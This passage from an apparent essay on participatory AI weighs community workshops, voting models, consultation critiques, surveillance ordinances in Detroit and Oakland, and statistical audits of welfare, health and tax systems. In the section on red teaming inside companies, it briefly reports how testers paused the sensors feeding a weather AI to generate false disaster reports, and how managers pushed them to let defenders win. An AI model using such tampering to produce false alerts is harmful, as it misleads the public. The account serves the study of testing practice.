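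Kim and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate speech detector over the answers. These filters flagged 1% and 2%, respectively, of the answers that people had labelled harmful, and every answer they flagged was a case of stereotyping. This supports the argument from lived experience, since the filters had no category for pity or for advice to hide one's disability. But the comparison is weak, because a hate speech detector isn't designed to flag a list of outdoor dangers. A better test would ask a current language model to apply the twelve categories.

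The raters also often disagreed with each other. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict on 73% of answers, but much of that agreement could be chance. If two raters each marked a quarter of the answers as harmful at random, they would agree on about 62% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.31 across pairs of raters. It was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters.

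Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people themselves dispute what counts as pity or erasure, since the same instructions led to much better agreement on physical danger. That seems plausible, although with four raters it could also reflect a few personal habits. Either way, somebody has to decide. Here it was the fifth rater, who had experience of red teaming but not of disability, and who supplied 57 of the 124 harmful verdicts. So in a project designed to let disabled people define the harm, nearly half of the harmful verdicts depended on the vote of someone without a disability. That person was also less likely to notice the subtle cases than raters whose own experience matched them. (Later experiments look more directly at whether testers should come from the group at risk.)

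### Who speaks for the group

Between them, the four raters had experience of limited mobility, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision. None was Deaf, so the team relied on workshop participants and published research for information about harms to Deaf people. Some such gap is unavoidable, because any group small enough to hold a discussion will leave someone out.

People who know a place can notice problems in generated images of it that an outsider might miss. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants suggested prompts, the researchers ran them through four image generators, and the participants discussed the results. Bangladeshis noticed that a prompt for Bangladeshi Language Day produced Hindi text. Pakistanis saw Peshawar reduced to a dusty street with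 a few rickshaws, without its markets and old woodwork.

One Indian participant, an academic, was a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. She pointed out that pictures of Dalit daily life showed only dirt and hardship, and that a Dalit family celebrating Diwali appeared in the style of upper-caste Hindus. Qadri and colleagues had not systematically recruited by caste, and they suspect that their English-speaking participants came largely from the urban upper classes. A slightly different group might have approved the Diwali picture, and the developers would then have believed that Indians had checked it. The researchers call their study community-centred rather than participatory because they chose which images the participants saw.

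The people a system affects most can be the hardest to recruit. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine learning projects. The organisers usually gave priority to intended users, such as doctors using a diagnostic tool, and had more trouble reaching other people the tool would affect, such as patients. They relied heavily on organisations they already knew. A welfare office that recruited this way would hear first from its caseworkers and then from claimants with a well-run advocacy group. Claimants who belong to no group might never hear about the project.

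### Voting on who gets the food

A workshop that ends with a list of harms leaves the decisions to others. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gave participants a more direct part in decisions about an algorithm that matches donated food with organisations that need it, for a service that transports the food on demand. The project built on work with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, had already studied how such services could be fair as well as efficient. Lizarondo worked for the nonprofit, so the researchers had a partner inside it.

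Participants in *WeBuildAI* disagreed about how to balance equity and efficiency. Short trips save drivers time, for instance, but can leave poorer, more distant areas with less food. Each participant built a small computer model of their own views, and the models then voted on their behalf.

Such a vote can settle a dispute. In an invented example, a driver, a donor and a charity worker each have a model that ranks three possible recipients. A recipient earns two points for each first place and one for each second place.

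| | Driver's model | Donor's model | Charity worker's model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 2 |
| School | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 4 |
| Distant shelter | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 3 |

The school wins the vote, although only the donor ranked it first. The models can supply the votes for every delivery, so people don't have to meet each time a restaurant has leftover food.

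Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* reports that taking part in the design improved procedural fairness. These are encouraging results from a small community with a shared purpose. But participants can use a ranking only to say who should get the food, not to say that the service needs more drivers or should leave the choice to a person. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite later reviews that similarly criticize many projects in the field for building clever ways to collect preferences without treating participants as co-designers throughout.

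According to UT Austin's *Current Projects*, researchers have since partnered with an international food rescue organisation to look for ways to spread the framework while keeping it true to local interests. This is harder than copying software because the original models don't reflect the views of drivers and charities in other cities.

### Where participation happens

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. It includes only projects whose public documents show some way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. Many projects involved people at more than one stage.

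| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Among the projects in the atlas, participation is most common at the stage where the Queer in AI group found the problem. That seems encouraging if the group is right, but the atlas's entry rule favours such projects because it excludes user testing that gives people no influence over decisions. Surveys with broader criteria find mostly consultation. Only six of the projects in the atlas are participatory audits.

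Mushkani warns that the atlas does not count every project. The searches ran mainly in English and German, and projects that report to funders leave more traces than neighbourhood groups do. The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects. The evidence also varies in quality, and Mushkani gave 25 records the lowest of three grades. The atlas is probably most reliable on the contrast between the top and bottom of the table, with people affected by AI getting to discuss what a system is for and how well it works far more often than they get to shape the model inside it.

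### One model for everyone

That contrast matters more now that many products share a few general-purpose models. A workshop works because its participants know one place or one kind of life well, but a general-purpose model serves everyone, including people whose wishes conflict. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that training such a model costs far more than any community process could afford, and they concentrate on systems that others build on top of one.

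Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, call this limit the participatory ceiling. They blame it partly on companies, which have little reason to share control and may fear public criticism if they invite advocacy groups in. The other cause, which would also affect public and open-source developers, is that a general-purpose model gives participants nothing definite to discuss. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in their own classroom, but has much less to go on when asked whether a model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions.

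Their example of participation at this level is a poll by Anthropic, which invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a language model. The company kept the principles that had wide agreement and dropped the more controversial ones. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it fits poorly with the argument from lived experience. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 people in such a sample. If they proposed a rule against a harm that only they had a name for, most of the other 980 might not know what it meant. Hermeneutical injustice involves concepts that aren't widely shared, and filtering for agreement works against these.

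Suresh and colleagues reply that participation should happen mainly at a level between the general-purpose model, which they call the foundation, and the single application, which they call the surface. One hospital's tool for writing up appointments is an example of a surface. The level between them, the subfloor, serves a whole domain, such as healthcare or journalism. It can include shared data, adapted models, audits and rules, and a nonprofit, a union or a local government could own it.

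The hospital tool, for example, has to transcribe what patients say, in many accents and dialects, without introducing medical errors. The developer of the general model knows too little about the clinics, and a single clinic has too few recordings of any one dialect. Patient groups could therefore pool recordings from their communities, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and list the risks that auditors should check. A group in a mostly Black community might ask for particular attention to maternal health. Each hospital would start with the shared model and list of risks, consult its own patients and staff, and remain free to reject the tool.

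A domain body could also put pressure on the level below. A single writer who objects to the use of their articles as training data has little leverage, but a media union could negotiate a licence and payment for all its members. The Scandinavian projects also drew their bargaining power from unions.

The plan is attractive but untested, because Suresh and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical cases. The nearest real precedent may be a project cited by Elmqvist and colleagues, in which Nekoto and colleagues (2020) built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with many contributors who had no formal training. The project grew by adding speakers of one language after another, so nobody had to speak for all of them. *DisaBench* also resembles a subfloor in some ways, because many developers could run the same 175 prompts. Kim and colleagues caution that translating the prompts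 would not be enough. "Handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English, so each language community would have to judge the wording again.

Suresh and colleagues themselves raise three concerns. Responsibility becomes harder to assign with three levels, since a hospital could blame the domain body for a harmful transcript, and the domain body could blame the developer. A body that claimed to represent everyone who speaks English would have the same problem as the general model. The work of collecting data and sitting on committees would fall on people who may already have too little time and money.

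The three levels leave a difficulty unresolved when people use general-purpose chatbots directly, as many do. The blind cook and the person afraid to go outside both put their questions to such models, with no hospital, union or disability organisation between them and the developer. A domain body could still write the categories and the test, as disabled people did for *DisaBench*, but only the developer could change the answers.

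## The case that participation fails without power to change the system

A developer can leave its model unchanged even after disabled people have written the categories of harm and the test. Critics of participatory AI think this usually happens. An institution that consults people about a system has normally already decided to build it, and it also decides which of their objections count. Suppose a welfare office asks claimants about a planned fraud model. Some find the draft letters confusing, others don't want the model to use their nationality, and a few say the office should stop treating claimants as suspects. The office can rewrite the letters in a week and remove nationality from the model in a month. It can't act on the last objection without giving up the project, so it records that objection and does nothing about it.

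The office can then truthfully report that it consulted claimants and changed its plans. Some critics therefore think consultation can do more harm than no consultation, since it makes the system appear to have approval that the claimants withheld. This is a much bolder claim than that consultation rarely changes much, and there is less evidence for it.

### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, begin with work that contributes to AI but is rarely called participation, such as labelling photographs for pay, solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, or carrying a phone that reports traffic. Most people get nothing for this work, and many don't know they are doing it. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask these people for consent, pay them and let them opt out. Such workers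 sometimes organise. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, describe Dynamo, a website for people who do small online tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In six months, 470 of them registered, discussed 22 ideas for action and turned two into campaigns, one of which produced guidelines for academics on fair pay for the workers they hire.

Participation as consultation is closer to what most organisations mean by "participation". Designers run a workshop or an online call for ideas, take what they need, and have no duty to return to the people who took part. Sloane and colleagues mention cities that require workshops before approving a building project, where the workshop can end up being held for show, to get the permit.

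Participation as justice means a long partnership that addresses the structural causes of harm, for example by giving people a way to seek redress. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this, partly because of how they make money from software. A company might consult people in one town and then sell the product in a thousand others, hoping to spend almost nothing extra. The views it gathered in the first town are less relevant to each new one. Four years later, Lupetti and colleagues still find participation as justice rare, and add that it often depends on individuals who give their own time and money.

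These distinctions help define participation-washing. A survey that achieves little is participation-washing only if its organisers present it as shared power. To check such a claim, one can ask which decision the participants could have changed.

### Co-optation

An institution can also take over participants' work or use their authority, which critics call co-optation. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) give British colonial rule in the 1920s as an early example, because administrators governed through local chiefs and used the arrangement to claim legitimacy. Six of the seven researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, so their warning applies to their own employers.

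The volunteers who built machine translation for African languages produced 46 benchmarks, including translation from English into 39 of those languages. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies with far more computing power could turn such work into products, keep the profits and become the authorities on African languages. They don't report that this has happened.

In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech recognition, and then kept the recordings away from companies. They require that any tool built with the data mainly benefit Māori people and that Māori people build it. They could insist on this because they controlled recordings that developers wanted. The repair workers at Örebro had similar power when they could hold up the railway's planning system.

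Birhane and colleagues also think participation is unsuitable for some decisions. In a democracy, citizens have a right to settle matters such as the coercive enforcement of law through elected institutions, and a company's workshop can't replace those institutions. This is a problem for some of the critics, because if an elected council hears the objections to a police system and approves it anyway, the objectors have lost a vote, which seems different from taking part in a workshop whose organisers did not intend to listen.

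### Injustice without a culprit

The philosopher Iris Marion Young helps to explain why critics care so much about a system's purpose. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she buys a car. When she finds a place, the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she has spent the money on the car. She faces homelessness because landlords, employers, planners and buyers all act within the law and the usual rules. Nobody has singled her out, and many other people are in her position. Young calls this structural injustice, in which social processes put a large group at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities.

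Testing outputs is a way to find wrong acts, and there are none in Sandy's story. A model that scored her as likely to miss a rent payment might be quite accurate. People in her position could explain what was wrong with using the score at all, but only if someone asked them and had to respond to their answers. In an earlier book, *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young proposed that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that affect them directly.

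Even a veto would leave much of the injustice in place. If tenants could block the landlord's scoring system, Sandy would avoid a bad score but still wouldn't have the money for the deposit. Young thought that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to join with others in changing it, which is far more than a design project could take on. Critics who rely on Young therefore have to accept that power over a system doesn't give people power over the conditions that make it harmful.

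### How much power projects give

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on 80 papers on participatory AI work and interviews with 12 of the researchers behind them. It records who chose the participants, what the participants could influence and how often they met with the project team.

| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
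| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers collected preferences or values, for example through surveys and interviews | 68 |
| Researchers met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had some say over the model, such as its inputs or thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
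| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

The last row is the most striking but the least informative, because Delgado and colleagues looked for papers about designing an AI system. A project whose participants had talked the researchers out of using AI would probably not have qualified. Their search terms also included "human-centered", which covers a lot of ordinary product research. That may be one reason they found people shaping a project's purpose far less often than Mushkani's atlas did. Both surveys found that people rarely get to shape the model itself.

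The interviews give some of the reasons for this: managers set the targets, grants run out, and academics need to publish. One researcher admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was still better than nothing. Another had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course for participants. A third, who worked on social welfare, had started with the people easiest to contact and left out those the project was supposed to benefit. Delgado and colleagues don't think every project should hand ownership to its participants, and it would be odd to require this for a decision like the layout of a screen.

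*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) placed recent projects on Arnstein's ladder. Most of the projects informed or consulted people, and few made them partners or delegated control to them. Corbett and colleagues also found that papers often obscure how much power participants had. This is a problem for both surveys, because "worked with" a community could mean sharing decisions for three years or holding one meeting.

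In commercial labs, too, participants get no power to make decisions, according to *Going public* (2023), which draws on interviews with practitioners. It found that participation there is expensive and scattered, and that companies have no incentive to be open about it. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) blames commercial incentives, because companies profit when more people adopt AI and so prefer to ask how to improve a product rather than whether anyone needs it. It proposes that people set up ways to hold developers accountable before development starts. For cities, *The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests rights to audit a system and agreed triggers for pausing it, because user surveys and one-off consultations give nobody an enforceable right to influence it.

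### The legibility trap

Critics have made these complaints for years, yet agencies still consult in much the same way. Pandey and Saxena argue that this is because the paperwork filters out the most important objections. They take the idea from James Scott, a political scientist who argued that states simplify society to administer it, for example by giving people fixed surnames so that officials could tax them.

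Pandey and Saxena describe a "legibility trap" that arises under three conditions. An agency can account only for what it has recorded. It chooses the headings of the record, such as attendance, themes and action points, before anyone has spoken. And the objections that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to use the system, don't fit those headings. When all three conditions hold, they argue, a kinder facilitator or a longer workshop won't help. An official acting in good faith could copy down every comment that fits the form and still leave out the main one.

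Pandey and Saxena also think the trap harms the people who keep speaking. They draw on the philosopher Kelly Oliver's distinction between testimony, which they apply to preferences and concerns that an agency can file, and witnessing, in which people speak about conditions that no form covers. If officials repeatedly collect testimony and never respond to witnessing, people may stop believing that political action is possible. The main evidence is the case of Tawana Petty, a Detroit organiser who described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. The claim is plausible, but one person's exhaustion can't establish a new category of harm, and campaigners who win are often exhausted too.

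Pandey and Saxena tested the idea on 22 documents about three American systems. They noted who spoke in each document, what words it used for the public's contribution and for the agency's decisions, where the public's views appeared, and what was missing. Because this method covers only what records contain, it can't show everything people said at a meeting or whether an official later changed their mind. Pandey and Saxena reply that they set out to study the record. That is fair, but their conclusions about who holds power go well beyond it.

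Identifying an omission also requires a separate record of what people said. Pandey and Saxena meant to include one community-written document for each case. In their list, they mark one for Detroit and one for Oakland, but none for Allegheny County, where their argument depends most on omissions.

### Allegheny County's meetings

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone calls the child welfare hotline to report suspected mistreatment, the tool scores the family's risk. The county says community engagement was a priority throughout the project and mentions six meetings about the tool, including three early ones for "key external stakeholders". The county also commissioned an ethical review, a process evaluation and an impact evaluation.

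Pandey and Saxena looked up who these stakeholders were. The process evaluation lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions any participation by the families whom the tool scores. Some of the advocacy groups may have spoken for them, but a parent who has been investigated knows things that an advocate might not.

The records include one concern from the meetings, about whether the tool would collect new data on families. Presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. The records don't mention the more basic objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. That objection is plausible, because a family that relies on public services leaves more information in government files than one that pays for private help.

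Pandey and Saxena take this objection from a 2019 study with affected families. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the study's researchers, was also lead author of the 2017 report on developing the county's model. So at least one person close to the tool had heard the objection, though no official document records that the county considered or rejected it. This supports the claim that the paperwork had no place for the objection.

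In their ethical review, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using "the most accurate predictive instrument". Their view has some force, because somebody has to decide what to do about each call, and a bad guess can leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong. But accuracy can't settle whether poverty should count against a family, especially if the records come from years of investigating poor families more often.

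Pandey and Saxena identify no change that the meetings made to the tool. A 2024 county evaluation again measured accuracy and the racial gap in how often calls lead to an investigation, which also depends on the workers' own judgement. The evaluation did not cover whether to use poverty as a predictor.

### Detroit's hearings

Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. They connected the technology to Project Green Light, a camera network. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups was fighting the contract at public council hearings and objecting to the whole system.

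On 29 September 2020 Petty told the council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate answered on behalf of victims of crime, who "want any and all tools that are possibly available". The council voted to extend the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty described a racial injustice and that the council treated it as one more preference to weigh against public safety.

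Their source for the exchange is a news report by WDET, a local radio station. Petty clearly lost the vote, but a reporter picks only a few sentences from a long meeting, so the report can't show that no councillor took up her argument. Tate also gave a reason. In a city where most people are Black, many victims of crime are Black too, and some of them may have wanted the cameras.

The collection also includes a July 2019 draft of the police policy on facial recognition and a policy dated the same year. Comparing the two could show whether public pressure changed the rules, but Pandey and Saxena report no such comparison.

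After years of organising, the campaign did win an ordinance, which the council passed in 2021. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council can approve in closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope". Pandey and Saxena treat the ordinance as the same trap in legal form, because the council made it workable for the police by leaving them a way round it. This seems too harsh. The campaigners lost on the existing contract and won only a weak rule for future purchases, which is little to show for years of work, but the campaign still had some effect.

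### What Robert Williams's lawsuit changed

The Detroit police were under pressure from a lawsuit as well as from consultation. They had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for theft after a facial recognition search pointed to him, and he sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawyers alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition when the police ran the search, and had not trained officers in its dangers. The case ended in a settlement on 28 June 2024. Williams himself received $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

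The settlement also restricts the police. According to the ACLU of Michigan, officers may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, even if a witness then picks the same person out of a photo lineup. They also need independent evidence before they hold such a lineup. This matters because the software searches for someone who looks like the suspect, and a witness may then pick that person because of the same resemblance.

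The ACLU (2024) lists further duties. The police must teach investigators that the technology misidentifies people of colour more often. They must review every case since 2017 in which they used it to get an arrest warrant, and tell the prosecutor if their only evidence was the match, or the match and a lineup. A federal court can enforce all this for four years, during which the police may change their policies only if the protections stay at least as strong.

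The police department gave a different account in a statement to Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). It said that general policies had guided its officers at the time of the arrest, and that it had since created a specific policy with three independent sign-offs. It had also announced new rules in August 2023, before the settlement. Police chief James White said then that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

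The ACLU of Michigan's own chronology supports part of this account. Detroit announced the changes after publicity about a third false arrest, of a woman who was eight months pregnant, and settlement talks began the following month. So the lawsuit was not solely responsible for the new rules. Its clearest contribution was to stop the police from quietly dropping them, at least until 2028.

The lawsuit got firmer results than the hearings, but on a narrower question. Petty wanted the police to stop using facial recognition, but the settlement lets them keep using it to find leads, and it has no terms on whether a mostly Black city should live under this kind of surveillance. A court could deal with Williams's arrest because he could show an injury and someone to blame. Young argues that in cases of structural injustice, often nobody can show both. Litigation is also a very bad way to find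 harms, because people have to suffer them before they can sue.

### Findings inside companies

Even professional testers, who work inside the institution, may struggle to get managers to act on their findings when testing starts late. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to the red teaming of generative AI. Eleven described testing that started after the software was built, and four described testing just before its release. By that stage a serious finding can mean an expensive redesign and a missed launch.

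One tester's team, working on weather prediction software, got into the back end, paused the sensors that fed the AI, and generated false reports of weather disasters. The reports had some entertaining touches, and the managers at first thought they might work as social media promotion. Then the managers became furious and ordered the team to stop, because they wanted the "blue team", the engineers defending the system, to win. The tester said the weakness was in the basic design and the defenders could not fix it. The managers knew about the fault, so a better test would not have helped.

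Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that a win for the blue team would avoid trouble later. An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second least compliant firm in the industry because regulators were then unlikely to single it out. Ren and colleagues also found something like the legibility trap in a government chatbot project. An outside expert received a list of four to five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. The exercise had no way to count terrible advice given in acceptable words.

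Some findings did get a response. When a user testing a therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, the company offered to meet them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. Early results for an app for trying on clothes and make-up fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the company that made it under a lot of pressure. The tester doesn't say whether the company fixed the faults, but the case suggests that companies take a finding more seriously when an outsider can block the release.

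The testers had little standing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. This looks a lot like what Sloane and colleagues call participation as work, even though these testers had contracts.

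Ren and colleagues rely on people's memories, and more than half of their interviewees had less than a year's experience. Chinese rules on banned content may also explain the keyword lists. The study can't establish how often companies bury findings, in China or elsewhere. But the problem probably isn't confined to China, since American officials reportedly withheld the results of the CAMLIS exercise for political reasons.

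### Oakland's power to refuse

Defenders of participation can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. The failures come mostly from consultation without power, and participants have sometimes had power. The research institute Data & Society (2023) cites evidence from several fields that well-run public participation can improve a programme or lead to its rejection. The Scandinavian unions had power because they could hold out for an agreement. Oakland, California, is a more recent example, involving public surveillance.

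Oakland residents organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port, and in January 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. A later ordinance requires departments to get the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation, and it can approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights will be protected. The department has to make the case for the technology, so residents don't have to prove that it will harm them.

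Pandey and Saxena consider this a partial escape from the legibility trap and name four conditions that made it possible: the law allowed for a refusal before any particular consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the burden of proof fell on the agency, and the agency had to report every year. Oakland's council had to carry out engagement before it could act, whereas Allegheny County carried out engagement and then described it in its own documents. Oakland's official privacy principles also include guidance from a campaign group, which warns against serving as "a passive receptacle for feedback".

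Oakland's commission can only make recommendations, like Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advised that city on a welfare algorithm. Arnstein would call this tokenism. Oakland goes further than that because its city council must by law hear the advice and justify its decision, but the power to refuse still belongs to the council.

Pandey and Saxena don't name a purchase that the process stopped. But Oakland did ban its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, as the Detroit campaigners wanted their city to do. The ban shows that a council can reject an entire technology. How much the commission contributed to the ban is unclear, since neighbouring San Francisco had passed a similar one two months earlier.

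The commission also struggled to do its job. Its nine members were volunteers, with no full-time staff to get information from city departments. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to hand over documents the commission requested. Pandey and Saxena don't report how the case ended. They also note that Oakland's ordinance, like Detroit's, has an exception for exigent circumstances. Their proposed remedies include public money for independent review and a rule that an agency must pass a yearly check to keep using a system.

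Three cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most, because Oakland had them all at once. Detroit's 2021 ordinance also requires a council vote, so a legal power to refuse may achieve little by itself. Researchers could test this better by comparing the 25 places in the United States that had passed some version of these surveillance laws by 2021. They could look at what each council rejected and whether commissions with paid staff did better than those without.

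Pandey and Saxena say a well-designed participatory project would prove them wrong if it made a public agency answer to a community without any outside legal authority. They found no such project in the literature they reviewed. This is some evidence for their view, but not much, because the literature consists largely of short research projects like the 80 that Delgado and colleagues read, and few of those had a public agency to constrain.

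The evidence that power helps is stronger than the evidence that consultation without power makes things worse. Showing the second would require comparing agencies that consulted people and ignored them with similar agencies that never asked, and Pandey and Saxena's three cases don't include an agency that never asked. Power also isn't enough without information. A commission that can make a council justify a surveillance system still needs to know whom the system flags and how often it is wrong, and in Oakland nine volunteers had to ask the police for the records.

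## The case for measuring outcomes across whole populations

In the invented welfare office, the model wrongly flagged honest applicants in group B more often than those in group A. But neither a flagged applicant in group B nor the caseworker could tell from that person's file whether the model would still have flagged them if they had belonged to group A. Advocates of population audits therefore think of unequal treatment as a difference in rates, and compare many cases to find it.

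Such a comparison also includes people whom testing and workshops tend to miss, like claimants who never complain or don't know a model scored them. And it measures the size of the gap, which an official can't dismiss as one person's bad luck.

### How a population audit works

An auditor first needs records of what happened to people. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) uses about 497,000 records covering 2017 to 2022 from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Each record pairs a job seeker with a vacancy. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send employers a shortlist.

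Next, the auditor chooses which groups to compare. The Barcelona audit compared groups by gender, age, education and country of origin, and by some combinations of these, although 24% of the records had no gender listed.

The choice of measure depends on what the records contain. To compare errors, an auditor has to know who deserved to be shortlisted, and the agency's data had nothing on skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell therefore compared how often each group was shortlisted, dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. An American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning.

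The auditor then makes the comparison both overall and within smaller categories. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates in Barcelona and 49.8% of those hired, which looks fair. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs, and there was no gap for the lowest-paid jobs.

These gaps are worth investigating, but they don't show who or what caused them. The men may have had more relevant experience. TalentClue also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they used those filters. The same person can appear in many records, so the statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. The results also depend on the year, since the overall gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

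If the system learned from past records, the last step is to examine its label, the recorded outcome it learned to predict. Records often don't contain what people care about, such as need or dishonesty, so developers use a stand-in. A system can predict the stand-in accurately and still be unfair if the stand-in is a worse measure for one group than for another. The Barcelona audit could not check this because TalentClue's matching method is secret.

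### A health score that predicted spending

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the classic case of a bad stand-in, a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Patients above the 97th percentile were selected automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

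The researchers got the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

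The gap came from the label the model was trained to predict, which was how much a patient would cost. By that standard the model was fair, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination. A model that predicted spending accurately therefore gave a sick Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

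To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label.

| What the model predicted | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

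Training the model to predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model became worse at finding patients with high costs but better at finding sick ones.

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on records, and the paper doesn't report whether the new label changed who got care.

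A patient could hardly have found this bias, because they would have had to know their own score and that White patients with the same score were healthier on average. A doctor saw patients one at a time, so a low score for a sick patient would have looked like an ordinary mistake. The enrolment figures suggest that doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the sickest patients at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

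Participatory design might have done better than this suggests. If someone had told a group of Black patients that the score predicted spending, they might have objected at once, because people who put off seeing a doctor know that a small bill doesn't mean good health. But someone would have had to tell them what the score predicted, and they still could not have measured the gap.

### What a system looks for

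*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined about 148 million American tax returns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked their method on taxpayers whose race they knew. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide because the estimates of race are imperfect, but even the low end is a very large gap.

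Much of the racial disparity in audits arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit paid through the tax system. The main programme for auditing these claimants targeted people who had claimed too much credit. Elzayn and colleagues simulated a programme that instead targeted claimants with the most unpaid tax in total, and it selected Black claimants less often than others. The largest sums came from claimants who hid business income, and these were disproportionately not Black. The simulated programme would find more unpaid tax, although each audit would cost more.

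The simulation used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers the IRS had picked at random. These gave the researchers evidence an agency wouldn't have if it investigated only flagged cases.

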